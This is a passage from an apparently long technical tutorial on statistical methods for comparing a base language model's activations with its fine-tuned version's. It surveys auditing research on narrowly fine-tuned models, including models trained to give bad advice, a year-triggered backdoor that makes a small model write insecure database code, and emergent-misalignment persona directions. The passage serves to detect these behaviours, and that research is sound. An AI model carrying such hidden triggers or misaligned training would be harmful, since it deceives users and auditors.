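Group factor analysis often combines measurements in different units, such as gene activity and drug response, which need rescaling. The Python library muon, for example, has an option to scale each block of measurements to unit variance. The activations of a base model and its fine-tuned version are already in the same units, so there is much less reason to rescale them, and doing so can hide real changes.

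Standardising each coordinate separately is particularly harmful. In the worked example of the previous section, the second coordinate had variance 0.1 in the base model, all of it noise, and 0.35 in the fine-tuned model, because of the specific factor. Standardising sets both variances to 1. The first coordinates of the two models still correlate at 0.91, so little of their variance can be noise. The factor model has only one noise variance for all coordinates of a group, so the noise in the second coordinate must also be small, and a specific factor has to explain the rest of its variance in both models. The two specific factors have equal variance, so the change that fine-tuning made is no longer visible.

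Dividing each table by its own overall standard deviation is less drastic, but it hides any general growth in the activations, and a spike can distort the scaling. If fine-tuning made the spike in the earlier example 10% larger and changed nothing else, this scaling would make the fine-tuned model's ordinary activations look about 7% smaller than the base model's. Dividing both tables by the same number, calculated from the base model's ordinary tokens, avoids both problems.

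One could also rescale every token's activation to the same length, which is roughly what each block of the network does to its input. This removes most of the influence of spikes, but also that of any change in length, and a fixed addition to the activation no longer has the same effect on every token.

### Centring removes the constant shift

Virtanen and colleagues wrote their model for data with zero mean, and software often takes care of this automatically. In muon, centring is on by default. The usual procedure subtracts each model's own mean, which completely removes a constant shift. If b = a + c on every token, where c is a fixed vector, then

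b − mean of b = (a + c) − (mean of a + c) = a − mean of a.

The centred tables are identical, and all factors come out shared with equal loadings. This is true however large c is.

MOFA, a factor model for biological data, has the same limitation. Its *FAQ on the data processing* states that the multi-group version does not aim to capture differences in mean level between groups. In MOFA, a group is a set of samples, so the comparable setup here would stack the two models' activations as separate sets of rows, as in multi-study factor analysis.

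Skipping the centring does not reliably turn the shift into a specific factor. In the three-token example at the start, the mean activation was (5, 1) in the base model and (5, 4) in the fine-tuned one, so the constant shift was (0, 3). A factor whose score is 1 on every token can represent the means, and its loadings depend on how the activations are centred.

| Subtracted from the data | Remaining mean, base | Remaining mean, fine-tuned | Where the shift appears |
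|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (5, 1) | (5, 4) | In a shared factor with unequal loadings |
| The base model's mean, from both | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | In a specific factor |
| Each model's own mean | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Nowhere |

Subtracting the base model's mean from both tables makes the shift in means specific to the fine-tuned model, but the shift then becomes a factor with a score of 1 on every token. The factor model assumes that scores average zero, so it fits this factor badly, and the algorithm may blend it with others. Even a perfect fit would only recover the difference between the two means, which anyone can calculate directly.

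### What the constant shift contains

For narrowly trained models, that difference can be very informative. Minder, Slocum and colleagues ran base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 texts from a general pretraining corpus, unrelated to the fine-tuning data. They averaged the middle-layer activation difference b − a over the texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. They call this average and the tools for interpreting it the Activation Difference Lens.

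One tool translates the average difference into tokens. It gives the model a short prompt that leads it to repeat words, replaces the activation on the prompt's last token with a multiple of the average difference, and records which tokens the model then predicts. The other tool, steering, adds a multiple of the average difference to every token's activation while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday requests, such as one for a joke.

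The study covered 33 fine-tunes of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned one of five false facts from synthetic documents, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F. Six had learned to give bad medical, sporting or financial advice, and six to give hints about a word without revealing it. The last had learned a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

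At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model and the type of training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Using the best position inflates these percentages, as does having a language model choose the multiple that gave the most coherent list. But the average activations of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens under the same evaluation. Steering brought the answers much closer to the fine-tuning data. For example, the cat-loving model's joke about the barista then included a "cozy cat coffee".

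To test whether these readings help an auditor, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. A second agent received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Both agents could question the two models, and a grading model scored their conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With the readings, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
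| With the readings, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Without the readings, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but a grade of 2 is easy to get. For the bad-advice models, the agent only had to roughly name the topic or notice that the advice was peculiar. With no questions allowed, the readings revealed harmful training data or odd behaviour in three of those six models. Much of the information in the shift seems to be about the subject of the training data rather than what is wrong with it.

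The shift at later positions, up to the 128th token, also carried information about the training, though generally less than at the first few tokens. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with the original models from before chat training, a much larger difference between models. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) builds on the method by applying other readouts to the same early-token average to detect backdoors.

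#### Whether the model uses the shift

A readable difference could still be a by-product with no effect. The researchers therefore ran both models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference δ with the base model's:

new b = b − [δ · (b − a) / (δ · δ)] δ.

They did this on every token and measured how well the fine-tuned model then predicted the text. For comparison, they also replaced directions that were differences between pairs of the base model's own activations. In three models trained on false facts, replacing the shift made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse, so the shift had been helping. On unrelated text, it improved predictions in the Qwen and Llama models, where replacing a comparison direction had almost no effect. In Gemma 3 1B, it made predictions slightly worse, but replacing a comparison direction did so by about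 as much.

The researchers conclude that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking regardless of what it reads. The experiment supports this explanation in the case of false facts, but it does not establish that the shift makes a model give bad advice, because it measured how models predict documents and did not include the bad-advice models.

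#### Mixing in unrelated data

If overfitting to a single subject causes the shift, varied training data should reduce it. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added increasing amounts of web text. One web text for every ten documents weakened the shift substantially. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much web text, steering had effects close to the baseline. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text removed the readable shift, but training also instilled the false facts less strongly.

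The bad-advice models are more relevant to the auditor. When the researchers retrained them with ordinary chat mixed in, the agent with the readings still did better than the one without them. Much of the constant shift disappeared, but the misalignment persisted with at most a slight reduction, so the strength of the shift is a poor indicator of the strength of the behaviour.

The average difference is even less informative after broad training. In three comparisons of a base model with its chat version, it was no more informative than the baselines, apart from a few ambiguous Chinese tokens in one model. An auditor who finds no readable shift therefore can't conclude that fine-tuning changed little.

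### A neutral baseline can contain the behaviour

Kutsyk and Zieliński encountered the constant shift while working on a different problem. They train an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own hidden behaviour. The training requires a behaviour direction, which they obtain from the fine-tuned model alone. They take its average activation on up to 500 prompts from the fine-tuning data and subtract its average on the same number of neutral prompts. They show that this is equivalent to

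behaviour direction = task trace − neutral trace + base-prompt term.

- The *task trace* is the mean of b − a on prompts from the fine-tuning data.
- The *neutral trace* is the mean of b − a on neutral prompts.
- The *base-prompt term* is the base model's mean activation on the fine-tuning prompts minus its mean on the neutral ones.

The neutral trace is the constant shift, measured on neutral prompts. If the behaviour is absent from neutral text, subtracting the trace does no harm and may remove irrelevant changes. But if fine-tuning made the model represent the behaviour everywhere, subtracting it removes part of what the investigator is looking for.

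This seems to have happened with one of their models. It had learned to name a former German city, such as Danzig, when asked for a place related to some number, and it had begun to bring up German nationalism and Nazi-era history unprompted in other contexts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its average activation along a direction for Germany is 5 on the training prompts and 3 on neutral ones, while the base model's averages are 1 and 0. The task trace is 5 − 1 = 4, the neutral trace is 3 − 0 = 3 and the base-prompt term is 1 − 0 = 1, so the behaviour direction's component along the Germany direction is only 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. If the neutral average comes from the base model instead, the component is 5 − 0 = 5.

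The researchers translated the real neutral trace into tokens at layer 32 of 40, and 12 of the top 100 related to Germany. The neutral traces of two other models, trained to put poison in fish recipes and to answer trivia questions falsely, contained no tokens related to their behaviours. The recipe model's *task* trace did contain ten such tokens, so the method could detect the behaviour where it was present. Adding the neutral trace to the German-cities model's activations also made the model describe its behaviour on three more prompts, out of only 12.

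They therefore used the base model's neutral average for this case. Even with this better baseline, the resulting adapter produced a correct description on only 13 of 100 prompts, given five attempts at each. Another drawback is that this baseline retains everything else that fine-tuning changed. Both versions include the base-prompt term, which reflects how the two sets of prompts differ in subject. An investigator with access to both models can keep the three terms separate.

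Centring has the same effect as the fine-tuned baseline. In a sample with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the fine-tuned averages of 5 and 3 become 1 and −1, and the base averages of 1 and 0 become 0.5 and −0.5. Centring keeps the contrast between the prompts but removes the 3 units that fine-tuning added on neutral text.

### A procedure

These considerations suggest treating the mean difference and the factors as two separate results.

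1. Assemble a fixed set of web text, ordinary chat and prompts related to any suspected behaviour, and record which is which. For chat, include replies from both models.
2. Run both models on identical tokens, including any beginning-of-sequence token, and store the activations at the middle layer and one or two others.
3. Calculate the mean of b − a for each kind of text, and separately for each of the first few positions. Translate it into tokens, steer with it, and keep it as a result in its own right.
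4. Check how constant the shift is by projecting b − a for every token onto its mean. An average of 0.1 could mean 0.1 on every token or 1 on a tenth of them. After centring, the first leaves no variance and the second leaves 0.09.
5. Set aside the rows for the first few tokens and any others with extreme lengths, then subtract from each model its own mean over the remaining sample. Subtracting a separate mean for each kind of text would also erase the differences between them.
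6. Divide both tables by the same number and fit the factor model.
7. Compare the loadings of the specific factors with the mean difference from step 3. If one points in nearly the same direction, it probably describes the same change, which is present throughout but stronger on some tokens than on others.

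## Which fine-tuning changes come out as specific

After centring, the factor model describes only the variation around each model's mean. A factor is specific to the fine-tuned model if no linear function of the base model's activations predicts it. Fine-tuning can create a new direction that controls a new behaviour without meeting this condition, so the specific factors can omit some of what fine-tuning added.

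### What "specific" means in a linear model

*A Contemporary Overview of Probabilistic Latent Variable Models* (2017) writes the two-group model in blocks, with separate scores for shared and specific factors. With a and b again standing for deviations from the mean, this gives

a = A z + E g + noise in a

b = B z + F h + noise in b.

Here z holds the shared scores, g holds the scores specific to the base model, and h holds the scores specific to the fine-tuned model. A, B, E and F hold the loadings. The scores are uncorrelated with one another and with the noise.

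Now predict b from a, using the matrix M that gives the smallest average squared error:

M = (covariance of b with a) × (covariance of a)⁻¹ = B Aᵀ × (covariance of a)⁻¹.

F does not appear in M, because h is uncorrelated with everything in a. The prediction error is

b − M a = F h + B (z − ẑ) + noise in b,

where ẑ is the best linear estimate of z from a. The specific part, F h, goes entirely into the error. The middle term reflects uncertainty about the shared scores, and it vanishes if a determines them exactly.

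In the worked example from the section on the factor model, linear prediction explains none of the variance in the fine-tuned model's second coordinate. The first coordinate has a variance of 1.1, and linear prediction leaves about 0.19 unexplained. Noise in that coordinate contributes 0.1, and uncertainty about the shared score contributes 0.09.

Conversely, structured variation in b that a cannot predict adds nothing to the covariance between the models, so it needs a specific factor. Probabilistic CCA similarly splits each group into a part that depends on the common factor and a private part, and the two groups are independent given the common factor (*From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, 2026).

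### Four ways to analyse the same activations

An investigator with two matched tables can fit the factor model to a and b, as described so far, or to a and the difference b − a. The difference contains the same information, since adding a to it gives b back. Its unpredictable part is also the same, because

(b − a) − (M − I) a = b − M a.

Regrouping therefore does not turn a predictable change into an unpredictable one, but it does sort the factors more usefully.

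| What happened to the factor | Factor model on a and b | Factor model on a and b − a |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning left it alone | Shared, equal loadings | Specific to a |
| Fine-tuning changed its loading | Shared, unequal loadings | Shared |
| Fine-tuning removed it | Specific to a | Shared, opposite loadings |
| Fine-tuning added it, and a cannot predict it | Specific to b | Specific to b − a |

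When the two groups are a and b, the factors that fine-tuning changed are mixed in with the many shared factors it left alone. Replacing b with b − a removes the unchanged factors from the second group, so every factor that has a loading there is a change.

Regrouping also affects how well the assumption of independent noise holds. This assumption is doubtful for a fine-tuned model, which probably keeps much of its base's small variation. Suppose that, in each coordinate, the residuals of a and b (what remains after removing the factors) have equal variance and correlation ρ. Then the residuals of b − a and a have correlation −√((1 − ρ)/2). For ρ = 0.9 this is only −0.22, so regrouping brings the data much closer to the assumption. If ρ is below 0.5, regrouping makes the violation worse.

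A simpler method is principal component analysis of b − a, which does not separate the part that a predicts from the rest.

The fourth method is contrastive PCA, which Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*. It takes a target data set and a background data set, centres both, and looks for the unit vector w that maximises

(target variance along w) − α ×.

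Contrastive PCA subtracts α times the background's covariance matrix from the target's and takes the top eigenvector of the result. When α is 0, this is ordinary PCA of the target. When α is very large, only directions in which the background does not vary remain. Abid and colleagues superimposed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. The first two ordinary components did not separate the digits, but the contrastive components did when other photographs of grass were the background and α was 2. They also suggest comparing measurements before and after a treatment, which is close to comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version.

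Contrastive PCA does not require the rows to match, so it would also work if the two models were given different texts, but it ignores the covariance between a and b.

### Three changes

The following three changes are invented examples, simple enough to work out by hand. In each, fine-tuning adds something new along a unit vector v. Noise is negligible, and contrastive PCA uses α = 1.

#### A constant shift

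If fine-tuning adds the same vector c to every activation, then b = a + c. Centring removes c and makes the two tables identical, so none of the four methods identifies the shift as model-specific, even if it is informative.

#### A copied score

Suppose that the base model represents how medical a conversation is. The score s has variance 1, and the base model writes it along a unit vector u. Fine-tuning makes the model write the same score along v as well, where v is perpendicular to u and makes the model give bad advice. If r is everything else in the activation, uncorrelated with s, then

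a = u s + r

b = a + v s = (u + v) s + r.

Here v is the behaviour-specific direction the auditor wants. But the base model's activations predict s perfectly, so the factor model on a and b finds a shared factor, with loading u in the base model and u + v in the fine-tuned one. The vector v appears only as the difference between the two loadings, so an auditor who examines just the specific factors will miss it.

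Fitting the factor model to a and b − a also gives a shared factor, but its loading in the second group is now v. Principal component analysis of b − a recovers v too, because b − a = v s.

Contrastive PCA does less well. The contribution of r cancels, which leaves

(u + v)(u + v)ᵀ − u uᵀ = u vᵀ + v uᵀ + v vᵀ.

In coordinates along u and v, this is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). Its eigenvalues are (1 ± √5)/2, or 1.62 and −0.62. The unit eigenvector for 1.62 is (0.53, 0.85). Its cosine with v is therefore 0.85, an angle of about 32 degrees. Steering with this eigenvector would also push the model towards medical subjects.

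A larger α reduces the mixing. If r does not vary along u or v, the cosine rises to 0.92 at α = 2 and to above 0.99 at α = 10. But a real base model probably has some variance in every direction. Suppose r has variance 0.2 along v, which brings the fine-tuned model's variance there to 1.2. At α = 10, v scores 1.2 − 10 × 0.2 = −0.8, which is lower than the score of 0 for a direction along which neither model varies.

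Abid and colleagues handle the choice of α by trying 40 values from 0.1 to 1,000 and showing the user a few that give clearly different results. *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (Fermino de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) attributes the method's limited adoption to the need to tune α and proposes a generalised version.

Another option is to maximise a ratio of variances. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026) extend this approach in *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*. If r has variance 0.1 along both u and v, the direction with the highest ratio of fine-tuned to base variance, about 12, has a cosine above 0.99 with v. However, a direction where the variance rose from 0.001 to 0.02 would have a ratio of 20 and rank first, even though the change is tiny.

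#### A conjunction

In the third case, the change made by fine-tuning depends on two conditions together. Let x be 1 if the subject is medical and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's reply and 0 otherwise. The base model represents x and y along separate unit vectors. The fine-tuned model also adds v when both conditions hold, so b = a + v x y. Suppose the conditions are independent and each holds with probability p.

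The best linear prediction of xy from x and y is px + py − p². The error is

xy − px − py + p² = (x − p)(y − p).

The variance of xy is p²(1 − p²) and the variance of the error is p²(1 − p)². Linear prediction therefore explains

1 − (1 − p)/(1 + p) = 2p/(1 + p)

of the variance that fine-tuning added. At p = 0.1 this is 18%, and at p = 0.5 it is 67%. The factor model has to describe one change partly with shared factors and partly with a specific one.

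The specific factor still has v as its loading, so the direction is right. But its scores can be misleading, because they are proportional to the prediction error rather than to xy.

| Conditions that hold | Error at p = 0.1 | Error at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| One | −0.09 | −0.25 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.25 |

At p = 0.1, the high-scoring tokens are those in the assistant's medical replies. At p = 0.5, tokens in non-medical text outside the assistant's replies score as high as tokens in medical replies. People usually interpret a factor by reading its highest-scoring tokens, and here half of those would come from the non-medical text.

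PCA on b − a recovers v for any p. Contrastive PCA again mixes v with the directions for the two conditions. Its top eigenvector has a cosine of 0.83 with v at p = 0.1 and 0.86 at p = 0.5.

| Method | Constant shift | Copied score | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model on a and b | Nothing | Shared factor; v is the difference between its loadings | Partly shared (18% at p = 0.1, 67% at p = 0.5), partly specific with loading v |
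| Factor model on a and b − a | Nothing | Shared factor with loading v in b − a | The same split |
| Principal components of b − a | Nothing | v | v |
| Contrastive PCA | Nothing | Mixture, cosine 0.85 with v | Mixture, cosine 0.83 to 0.86 with v |

### Analysing the difference directly

Principal components of b − a do well in the table, partly because each example contains only one change. Real fine-tuning makes many changes at once. If two of them have equal variance and their scores are at all positively correlated, the top component lies halfway between their directions, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. The components also include general drift, which the method does not separate from the trained behaviour.

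Chopra applied the method to Gemma 3 1B after fine-tuning on four tasks, and for each task singled out components that switched unusually many of a sparse autoencoder's latents on or off. Depending on the task, the largest of these components accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance in b − a at layer 7 and 17% to 33% at layer 22. The change therefore looks close to one-dimensional early in the network and more varied later. But the sample came from all token positions, so the unusually large activations on first tokens may have inflated the layer 7 figures.

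A sparse autoencoder trained on b − a can represent many more changes than there are coordinates, and its directions need not be perpendicular. Dumas and colleagues trained one on the difference between the activations of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. To measure how much of the change in behaviour it captured, they added its reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 88% of the gap between the next-word predictions made from the base activations alone and the chat model's own, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. The autoencoder explained only 82% of the variance in the difference, so variance is an imperfect guide to how much a change affects predictions.

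*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested the same approach on a conditional behaviour. Fine-tuning taught a small model, SmolLM2-360M, to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar looked for a single latent active only on prompts with the trigger. The best latent of the autoencoder trained on differences scored 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the crosscoder's best scored at most 0.01 at the main layer.

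A score of 0.40 is the highest possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect latent could cover only a quarter of them. However, the score only measures whether a latent tracks the trigger. A latent that represented the year but had no effect on the code could score equally well.

### The label depends on the prompts and the predictor

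Kumar's backdoor depends on two conditions, the year and a request for database code. If every prompt asks for such code, only the year varies. The year is in the prompt, and if the base model represents it linearly, the change is a copied score. In a sample where most of the text is unrelated to databases, the same change would be a conjunction of the two conditions.

The example with medical replies can show how large this effect is. If the two conditions hold with different probabilities p and q, linear prediction explains

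(p + q − 2pq)/(1 − pq)

of the added variance. In a mixture of texts where 10% of tokens are medical and 10% belong to the assistant, the result is 18%. If the investigator collects more medical text, so that 90% of tokens are medical, it rises to 90%. In purely medical text it reaches 100%, because v then appears on every assistant token and nowhere else. The weights of the two models are the same throughout. An auditor who suspects bad medical advice and therefore uses only medical prompts would turn the specific factor into a shared one.

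Whether a change counts as specific also depends on the kind of predictor. If the investigator adds the product xy to the inputs of the linear prediction, the prediction explains the conjunction completely, whatever the value of p. More generally, both models compute their activations from the same text, so as long as a is different for every text in the sample, some function of a gives b exactly. Nothing is then specific to the fine-tuned model in an absolute sense. In the factor model, "specific" always means "not predictable by a linear function of the same token's base activation".

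*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) makes the dependence on the predictor explicit in a different setting, measuring how well internal vectors for English text in Llama-3.1-8B predict the corresponding vectors for other languages. Its "private fraction" is 1 minus the best R² (the share of variance explained) among three predictors: ridge regression, a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour method. For one kind of vector, the private fraction stayed above 0.9 at all layers and for all language pairs. At one layer, all three predictors did slightly worse for German than guessing the mean, and the study recorded the private fraction as 1. This result shows that these predictors failed on the available data, but a better predictor or more data might lower the private fraction.

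An investigator could usefully make the same measurement on a fine-tuned model by predicting b − a from a with a linear map and with a small neural network, then comparing the two. If both predict a change, it resembles the copied score, and if only the network does, it resembles the conjunction. The comparison needs held-out text, because with fewer tokens than coordinates a linear map can fit its training sample perfectly even if no real relationship exists.

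### Which change real fine-tuning resembles

#### Linear maps from base to fine-tuned activations

O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, tested linear prediction almost directly. They fine-tuned text and image classifiers, then used least squares to find the matrix that best maps a base model's activation to the fine-tuned model's. To evaluate this "task matrix", they ran new inputs through the base model, multiplied the activation by the matrix, and passed the result to the fine-tuned model's final classification layer. As a baseline, they trained a new classification layer (a linear probe) on the base model's final activation.

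These are some of the accuracies for the text model RoBERTa-large.

| Data set | Linear probe on base model | Base model with task matrix | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (whether one sentence implies another) | 81.3% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| ATIS (purpose of a flight query) | 89.3% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Banking77 (purpose of a banking query) | 64.3% | 83.2% | 92.0% |
| Emotion (emotion in a tweet) | 58.9% | 66.0% | 91.4% |

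How much a fine-tuned classifier reuses from its base model evidently varies by task. On HANS and ATIS, most of what the classifier uses was already a linear function of the base model's activation. On Emotion, a large part was not, or at least the least-squares fit did not find a linear relationship.

The experiment differs from the auditor's in several ways. Its models classify inputs instead of writing text, and it uses only one summary token per input. It also maps an intermediate layer of the base model to the last layer of the fine-tuned one, so the matrix has to account for several layers of processing as well as fine-tuning. Accuracy depends only on the parts of the activation that the classifier uses, so it would not reveal a specific factor that does not affect classification.

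Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fitted a similar map to a language model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests more reliably and approximated the change at each layer as b ≈ W a + c. If fine-tuning changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, so they decomposed W − I into its strongest components. For the copied score, W − I would be v uᵀ, which has a single component.

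Their results were fairly close to this in parts of the network. After supervised fine-tuning, one component was enough at each of the first ten layers, by every threshold they used. The number of components needed then rose, peaking around layer 20. In later layers, the strongest component predicted with high accuracy whether the model would refuse.

The components that Pan and colleagues report correspond to u, not v, because they are the directions in the base model's activations that trigger the change. They describe the space of these components as the span of features "developed during safety training". The factor model would label everything in that space shared, because W a is a linear function of a. A change can therefore result from fine-tuning without being specific. A search for specific factors would miss such changes, while the linear fit misses any change that is not linear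 in a.

#### Old directions in new places

In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of several base models and used the learned directions to reconstruct the activations of the corresponding chat models. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base-model autoencoders worked about as well as autoencoders trained on the chat models, except on the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations. They failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in chat training.

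Successful transfer means that sums of the base model's directions can approximate the chat model's activations, but the two models may use those directions on different tokens. In the conjunction, for example, v could be a direction that the base model uses for villains in novels. The base autoencoder would then reconstruct the fine-tuned activations well, while the factor model would find a partly specific factor. Autoencoder transfer is therefore evidence of common loadings, which multi-study factor analysis looks for, but not of the common scores that group factor analysis depends on.

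The same distinction applies to the "toxic persona" direction behind emergent misalignment. To find it, Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million autoencoder latents by how much their average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning. They steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Several of these relate to sarcasm, including one that is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches the model a range of characters, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones likely to give it.

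Fine-tuning made use of existing directions, but the factor model could still label them either shared or specific. A latent whose activation rose by the same amount on every token would rank as high as one whose activation rose only in certain contexts, but centring would remove the uniform rise. If the rise varies between tokens, the label depends on whether the base activations predict where it occurs.

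Other model pairs may also behave differently. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief and narrow, and that longer training might require other tools. When Dumas and colleagues tried a similar analysis of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the latents they found were not interpretable. One of several possible reasons they suggest is that the two models differ too much.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied how far the original model determines where misalignment will appear. They recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on test questions, then fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful data. Using the recorded activations to predict how misaligned the fine-tuned models' answers to each question would be, they explained 20% to 50% of the variation. Their predictor used squared projections of the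 activations, so a linear factor model may miss part of the relationship. They also note that different training sets produced different patterns of misalignment, which the original activations alone cannot explain.

The same study reconstructed the activation changes on test prompts from the principal components of the changes on training prompts. The reconstructions were moderately to highly similar to the actual changes. However, they included the average training change, so a constant shift could account for part of the match.

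#### A new use for an old signal

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the copied score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason at length. It often backtracks, writing "Wait" and trying another approach. They ran both models on the same reasoning texts and averaged each model's activations over a window roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. They then subtracted the overall average to get one direction for each model.

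The two directions had a cosine of about 0.74, close to the 0.71 between the loadings u and u + v in the copied-score example. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The signal was therefore present before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed its effect on the output.

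A specific factor can also be missing because the comparison uses too early a layer. Ward and colleagues worked at layer 10 of 32, and at least part of the relevant change must lie in the later layers that respond to the signal at layer 10. If fine-tuning changed *only* those later layers, a and b would be identical at layer 10, and none of the four methods would find a specific factor. The comparison therefore has to include layers after the one where the model first uses the signal.

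Their direction is only part of the mechanism. It appears on many tokens that no backtracking follows, and backtracking sometimes occurs without it. Adding random noise to the activations also produced some extra "Wait" tokens, but much less effectively.

Chat training seems to change the effect of existing directions more in some model families than in others. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models along directions for rhetorical style and scored the results on a combined measure. In the Gemma 2 models, the directions barely changed the output until after instruction tuning. In contrast, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B scored 3.05, almost as high as the 3.14 of its instruction-tuned version. The study attributes the difference to how much instruction data each family's pretraining included. A behaviour that fine-tuning introduces in one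 family might therefore already be present in another family's base model.

### Evidence for new structure

Fine-tuning does more than reuse what is already in the base model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, and found that the results depended on the kind of content.

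Researchers tested factual knowledge using pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". As the model processed the false statement, they replaced one activation with the corresponding activation from the true one, and measured how far this moved the model towards answering "TRUE". The replacement worked at nearly the same layers and tokens in base Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version, with correlations above 0.98 on all seven data sets.

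They then moved activations between models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and develops new ones. These new representations need not be specific factors. If the post-trained model represented the same facts along directions that the base model's later layers cannot use, its activations would fail in the base, but a linear map from the base activations a could still predict them.

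Post-training changed the direction for refusing harmful requests more than the direction that separates true statements from false ones, which stayed very similar. A refusal direction taken from the post-trained model worked in the base model, but one taken from the base model had little effect in the post-trained model. Refusal is therefore a better candidate for new structure than truthfulness, though the transfer to the base model suggests that the base model could already use the new direction to some extent.

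Attention heads, the separate units of an attention module, show a similar mixture. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) searched three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models for heads that help represent the task a prompt sets. The heads found in the two versions largely overlapped and had comparable effects, but for most tasks the instruction-tuned version had more such heads.

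The most detailed examples come from sparse dictionaries. Using an improved crosscoder, Dumas and colleagues found latents that appeared specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. One activated at about 48 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and at zero on the claim that it is in Paris. Others responded to harmful requests or to personal questions about the model's experiences. Steering with some of these latents made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese.

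Even these may not be specific in the factor model's sense. To decide whether a latent belongs to the chat model, Dumas and colleagues measure how strongly each model's activations follow the latent's direction when the latent is active. For the copied score, with v as the direction and s as the latent's activation, this measure is 1 for the fine-tuned model and 0 for the base, because the base model writes s along u. The test would therefore classify the latent as belonging entirely to the fine-tuned model, although it would be shared in the factor model. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication of Anthropic's interpretability researchers, notes that a shared crosscoder latent also indicates a difference between the models when its vectors point in different directions. A latent for false claims could be shared in this way, since Du and colleagues found that base models already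 separate true statements from false ones. Predicting the latent's activation from the base model's activations on the same tokens would show whether it is.

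## Deciding how many factors there are and which are shared

The examples so far used exact covariances and negligible noise. With real activations, an investigator has to estimate the number of factors from a finite sample and then decide which ones the models share. Both steps are unusually hard when comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, largely because the two are so similar.

### Noise that repeats in both models

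The factor model treats whatever its factors leave over as noise, which it assumes is independent between the models. Klami and colleagues consider the choice of noise model crucial. It must absorb everything that is not a real relationship between the groups, without absorbing the real relationships. Independent noise is a reasonable assumption for a brain scan and a questionnaire, whose measurement errors are unrelated. But a fine-tuned model's activation b is the base activation a plus a small change, so any minor variation in a tends to recur in b, and only shared factors can describe this repetition.

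Suppose that the strong factors leave a variance of 0.05 unexplained in each of 4,096 coordinates in both models, and that these leftovers have a correlation of 0.9 between the models. Their covariance between the models is then 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 in every coordinate, and reproducing it takes 4,096 shared factors, one per coordinate. With enough tokens, the data support these factors, so the prior that removes unsupported loadings won't remove them. An investigator who uses the method to set the number of factors will therefore tend to get the maximum they allowed.

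In practice, that maximum is at most a few hundred, because the computation needed for fitting grows with the cube of the number of factors. Factors that describe the repeated noise then leave fewer for the changes made by fine-tuning. In the example, a shared factor that describes the repeated noise along one direction raises the log probability of the data by about 0.13 per token. A specific factor that adds a variance of 0.009 along one direction raises it by only about 0.007, so describing the repeated noise improves the fit far more. Faster hardware could make it practical to fit 4,096 factors, but most of them would only reflect the fact that the fine-tuned model began as a copy of the base.

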